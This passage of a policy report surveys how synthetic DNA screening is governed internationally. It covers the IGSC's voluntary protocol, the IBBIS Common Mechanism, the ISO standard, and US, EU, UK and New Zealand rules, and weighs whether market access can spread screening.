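The G7 works on biological threats mainly through the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. The group launched the partnership in 2002, when it included Russia and was called the G8, and the partnership has since grown to about 30 members. Members coordinate and fund projects that keep weapons and dangerous materials away from people who would misuse them, for example by making laboratories more secure. The partnership is not a treaty body and has no authority over companies.

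In October 2022, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit based in Washington, briefed governments on screening at a Global Partnership conference in Berlin. The briefing reached officials who have money to spend on biosecurity, which BWC diplomats usually do not. It was only advice, and neither the briefing nor membership of the partnership obliged governments to make providers screen.

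A formal G7 commitment would matter more to providers than the group's small membership suggests. Alexanian and colleagues' list of places that host synthesis companies includes every G7 country, either by name or as part of the EU. G7 governments can regulate companies on their own territory, whereas the WHO can only advise. But a G7 declaration would be a political promise that each government would still have to turn into national rules. It would also not apply to China or India, which host providers too. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement might see it as another set of controls designed by rich exporting countries.

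### The Global Health Security Agenda

The Global Health Security Agenda is a broader, voluntary group of more than 70 countries, along with international organisations and companies, that tries to improve how the world prevents and responds to disease outbreaks. The WHO recommends its material on biosafety and biosecurity to governments. The agenda's working group on that subject issued a statement in 2024. The statement can influence the health ministries that take part, but it has no legal force, and providers don't have to change anything unless a government or customer insists.

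The WHO also refers governments to the joint external evaluation, in which outside experts assess how well a country can prevent, detect and respond to health threats. The evaluation is also voluntary, but it gives health officials a regular occasion to look for gaps in their rules, and they could include DNA orders in that review.

### Reaching providers through their customers

None of these bodies can order providers to screen, but they can influence providers' customers. In its scenario, the WHO asks whether the university requires staff to order only from IGSC members or from companies that have signed a code of conduct. A university can adopt such a rule without a new law. The rule also gives foreign companies a reason to screen, as the US funding condition did.

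Members of the Global Partnership could set the same condition for laboratories they support abroad. They would need to ensure that those laboratories could still get DNA quickly and at a reasonable price, or the condition would draw the familiar complaint about Article X. The condition would also not affect private buyers who have no university or sponsor. To cover those buyers' orders, governments would have to regulate the DNA providers.

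## What part have industry and the IGSC played in making a norm?

Industry wrote the first rules for synthesis screening, before any government issued guidance. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which five companies founded in 2009, now has 34 members, and diplomats and the WHO cite its work. But joining is voluntary, and only about a tenth of the world's known providers publicly show that they screen. Supporters of wider screening have responded with free software and an international standard. The United States has made screening a condition of its research funding, and the European Union may require it by law.

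### Two codes in 2009

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening back to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. By the mid-2000s, private organisations were developing screening software for gene synthesis companies to use voluntarily. In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London flat. According to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), by the US engineering biology consortium EBRC, the order drew considerable attention to the problem.

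In 2009, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) issued a code of conduct, and the IGSC issued its Harmonized Screening Protocol. Both called for sequence screening, customer screening, record-keeping and cooperation with the authorities over suspicious activity. They differed over whether software could do all the screening or an expert had to review the results. Expert review costs more, but it is now the usual practice for flagged orders.

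The IGSC became the better known of the two groups. It keeps a formal list of members, whereas nobody knows how many providers follow the IASB code, according to Alexanian and colleagues. The trade magazine GEN reported that the IGSC's five founders (Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GeneArt, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies) made 80% of all synthesised genes at the time.

The founders had commercial reasons for wanting common rules. GeneArt's chief executive, Ralf Wagner, said in the consortium's founding statement, published by Bionity, that the industry's growth "depends on an impeccable safety record". A disaster involving one company's DNA would probably bring suspicion and regulation on all of them. In ATUM's copy of the statement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, Nick Yan of GenScript argued that real gains in biosecurity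 required companies to harmonise their practices. Competitors that follow common rules also can't win orders by skipping the checks.

### What the IGSC asks of its members

Under the first of the 2009 protocol's five core components, members compare the complete sequence of every gene order with a consortium-built database of regulated pathogens and with at least one of the large international sequence collections. In a 2017 revision, members also agreed not to make any sequence whose closest match is variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The IGSC announced the revision in January 2018, in a statement carried in SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy* (2018), and presented the protocol as a way for providers to meet US guidance and other international standards.

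The current version of the IGSC's Harmonized Screening Protocol, 3.0, dates from 2024. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, say it sets shared baselines for how closely a sequence must match a dangerous one before a provider flags it, when the provider must escalate an order, and what records the provider must keep. These baselines are meant to make it harder for a customer refused by one member to find another that will accept the order.

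A company has to show that it can screen before it joins the IGSC, but EBRC pointed out that, as of 2022, members did not have to retake the test. A member could therefore let its standards slip and still advertise its membership. An IGSC working group has developed a prototype set of test sequences for measuring how accurately companies screen. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that this is difficult because biological risks are very broad and definitions of them are ambiguous. Two companies could therefore disagree about a sequence without either being wrong.

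The consortium had 23 members in 2022 and now has 34 in nine countries, though some are not synthesis companies and are not bound by the protocol. The members include BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two major Chinese providers. China has no national rules on screening, so the consortium has made more progress there than diplomats have.

Governments and international bodies have used the industry codes as a reference point for good screening almost from the start. The BWC's secretariat described both codes in 2009, and Germany did so again in 2011, adding that the new US guidance was in line with them. In the WHO's fictional scenario, the supervisor's choice of a provider outside the IGSC is a warning sign. In 2024, a group of scientists working on AI for protein design also drew up principles that commit signatories to buy synthetic DNA only from providers with industry-standard screening.

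### The limits of a voluntary club

In 2017, the IGSC estimated its share of the global market at 80%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. So the WHO's figure of 20% outside the consortium is probably a share of sales.

Many more companies are outside the IGSC than in it. In December 2025, IBBIS, the Geneva body that develops screening tools, released a Global DNA Synthesis Map. Using its data, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. The true number is probably higher, since a company can screen without advertising it. The 34 IGSC members would make up fewer than one in twenty of these providers, which is consistent with the 80% figure if a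 few large companies fill most orders. For security, the number of companies is at least as important as their sales, because a malicious customer needs only one willing provider.

Companies outside the consortium also have a cost advantage. According to the Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University, some US companies and many foreign ones do not screen, which gives them a market advantage even though the cost of screening is modest. A provider that screens little can also deliver faster and ask for less paperwork. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem. They cite studies of Britain and the EU which found that screening can make economic sense. But most of the benefit goes to the public, while the provider pays for the screening.

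Benchtop synthesisers are a further problem because the protocol applies only to orders. Manufacturers can build checks into new machines but have much less control over those they have already sold.

### From club rules to a global baseline

In 2020, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the World Economic Forum published a report calling for a global framework for accessible, safe and secure DNA synthesis. The report drew on the discussions of an international working group. NTI then spent about two years working on specifications for the Common Mechanism with a group of experts called the Technical Consortium. The plan included sequence screening, resources for customer screening, and work with the makers of benchtop synthesisers.

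The Common Mechanism is free because cost is one of the barriers to screening it is meant to remove. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* also lists the difficulty of fitting screening into existing commercial practice, making it international, and adapting it to benchtop machines. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped develop the mechanism. IBBIS, which launched in 2024, now runs the mechanism from Switzerland, partly so that it does not seem to belong to any one country's system. IBBIS also convenes a DNA Screening Standards Consortium, which tries to harmonise definitions and agree on minimum expectations.

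Free software removes only part of the cost of screening. A provider still has to pay someone to review flagged orders, and it may lose customers who do not want to answer questions. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, written by the software's developers, concludes that companies need further incentives to screen, particularly outside the United States.

The International Organization for Standardization published a standard, ISO 20688-2, in March 2024. It mainly covers the quality of synthetic genes and longer DNA, but a section on biosafety and biosecurity says that all DNA producers should "use a sequence screening mechanism to evaluate ordered sequences". In ISO documents, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, and no country has to adopt the standard. Its main advantage is that it came out of international negotiation, so a government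 can refer to it in law without appearing to copy the rules of an American-led industry group.

Uptake remains low where governments have not acted. IBBIS interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported little or no screening by the providers they used, largely because few of these countries have clear rules on DNA synthesis. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Joshua Monrad and colleagues, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). The map identifies screening at about 10% of providers, so voluntary adoption would have to grow much faster to reach that goal.

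### National rules

The United States now has the most detailed rules in force or being phased in. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy to replace the 2024 framework. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would require screening in the private sector too.

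The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. The Act would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells nucleic acids in the EU, and would require benchtop synthesisers to have built-in screening. Member states would audit providers, and penalties could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

Britain's 2024 guidance covers sequence screening, customer screening and benchtop synthesisers, and explains when a provider should escalate an order. It is voluntary, and Britain has no equivalent of the US funding condition.

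New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would have the government approve and oversee providers, and would make it an offence for them not to comply. The bill has stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which have little to do with screening.

### Can market access do what diplomacy has not?

Ishan Mehta and Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argue that US rules can spread screening through trade. By their figures, US customers account for 30–40% of global synthetic DNA purchases. Any provider selling to them would have to meet US requirements, wherever it is based. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign companies would change their practices to keep access to the US market.

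If US purchasing rules followed the ISO standard, a provider could use one certificate in several countries. Trade agreements could then commit governments to recognise each other's certificates. Neither step needs a new treaty or the consent of every BWC party.

The argument about speed is convincing, even though the United States took 16 years to move from its first voluntary guidance to a policy with verification and penalties. Over the same period, the BWC parties have agreed on only one line about gene synthesis, and it does not mention screening.

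The estimate of half the world's orders is doubtful under the current rules because it is based on all US purchases, while the November policy covers only buyers with federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The privately funded share of all synthetic DNA orders could be larger, since pharmaceutical companies are among the main buyers. NTI notes that suppliers with both kinds of customer may choose to screen everyone, but nothing requires them to. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

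Experts who welcomed the policy raised similar doubts. Wang Fang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes the policy will lead companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it applies only in the United States and covers new benchtop synthesisers but not the many already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to.

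Market access also depends on the policy of one government. The 2024 framework lasted about two and a half years, and for much of that time its status was in doubt because President Trump had withdrawn the order behind it. A future president could revise the new policy just as easily. NIST has to write the standards, test the screening tools and maintain the list of sequences of concern, all "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the funding was uncertain. A foreign provider might reasonably wait before investing in a system to meet these rules, though an act of Congress would give it more confidence.

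### Who writes the rules?

One objection to compulsory screening is that it could favor large companies over small ones. Industries seldom ask for regulation, but major US synthesis companies have endorsed a law covering the whole US market. They have an obvious legitimate reason, since they already pay for screening and some of their competitors do not. But a large company can also spread the cost of compliance over more orders than a small one can, so strict rules might keep new competitors out. Mehta and Hopkins call this a risk of regulatory capture, meaning that regulation serves the companies it is supposed to control.

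The paper's remedy is for small providers to buy screening from specialist companies, and for NIST to publish clear standards that anyone can use. This would lower the cost of entering the market. But nearly all the specialist companies are American, and the paper also recommends tax incentives and export finance to help them sell abroad. This would give some support to a government that already suspects screening is a trade barrier.

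Support for mandatory screening extends well beyond the companies that might profit from it. GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, addressed to US lawmakers in 2026, brought together life scientists, the heads of major AI laboratories and critics of AI. The demand for regulation is therefore less likely to be simply a commercial manoeuvre, though the large providers could still have too much influence over the details.

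Countries without large providers complain instead that they have little say in the rules. A company in Kenya that wanted US-funded customers would have to screen against a list maintained by a US agency. Mehta and Hopkins argue that screening policies spread among the United States, Britain, the EU and New Zealand partly because of informal networks of officials. Governments outside those networks are likely to see the rules only after others have settled them.

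Rules written for the most advanced companies may also be too demanding for the rest. Zakaria and colleagues, who include staff of IBBIS and of SecureDNA, another developer of screening tools, warn that providers elsewhere may give up entirely if they must start with the most sophisticated methods. They recommend starting with basic sequence screening, simple identity checks and record-keeping, and adding more demanding measures later. Some providers would then have weak checks for years. But starting with the basics would cost a small company much less, and it might be easier to agree on at the BWC, where countries without a synthesis industry have the same power to block a text as the United States.
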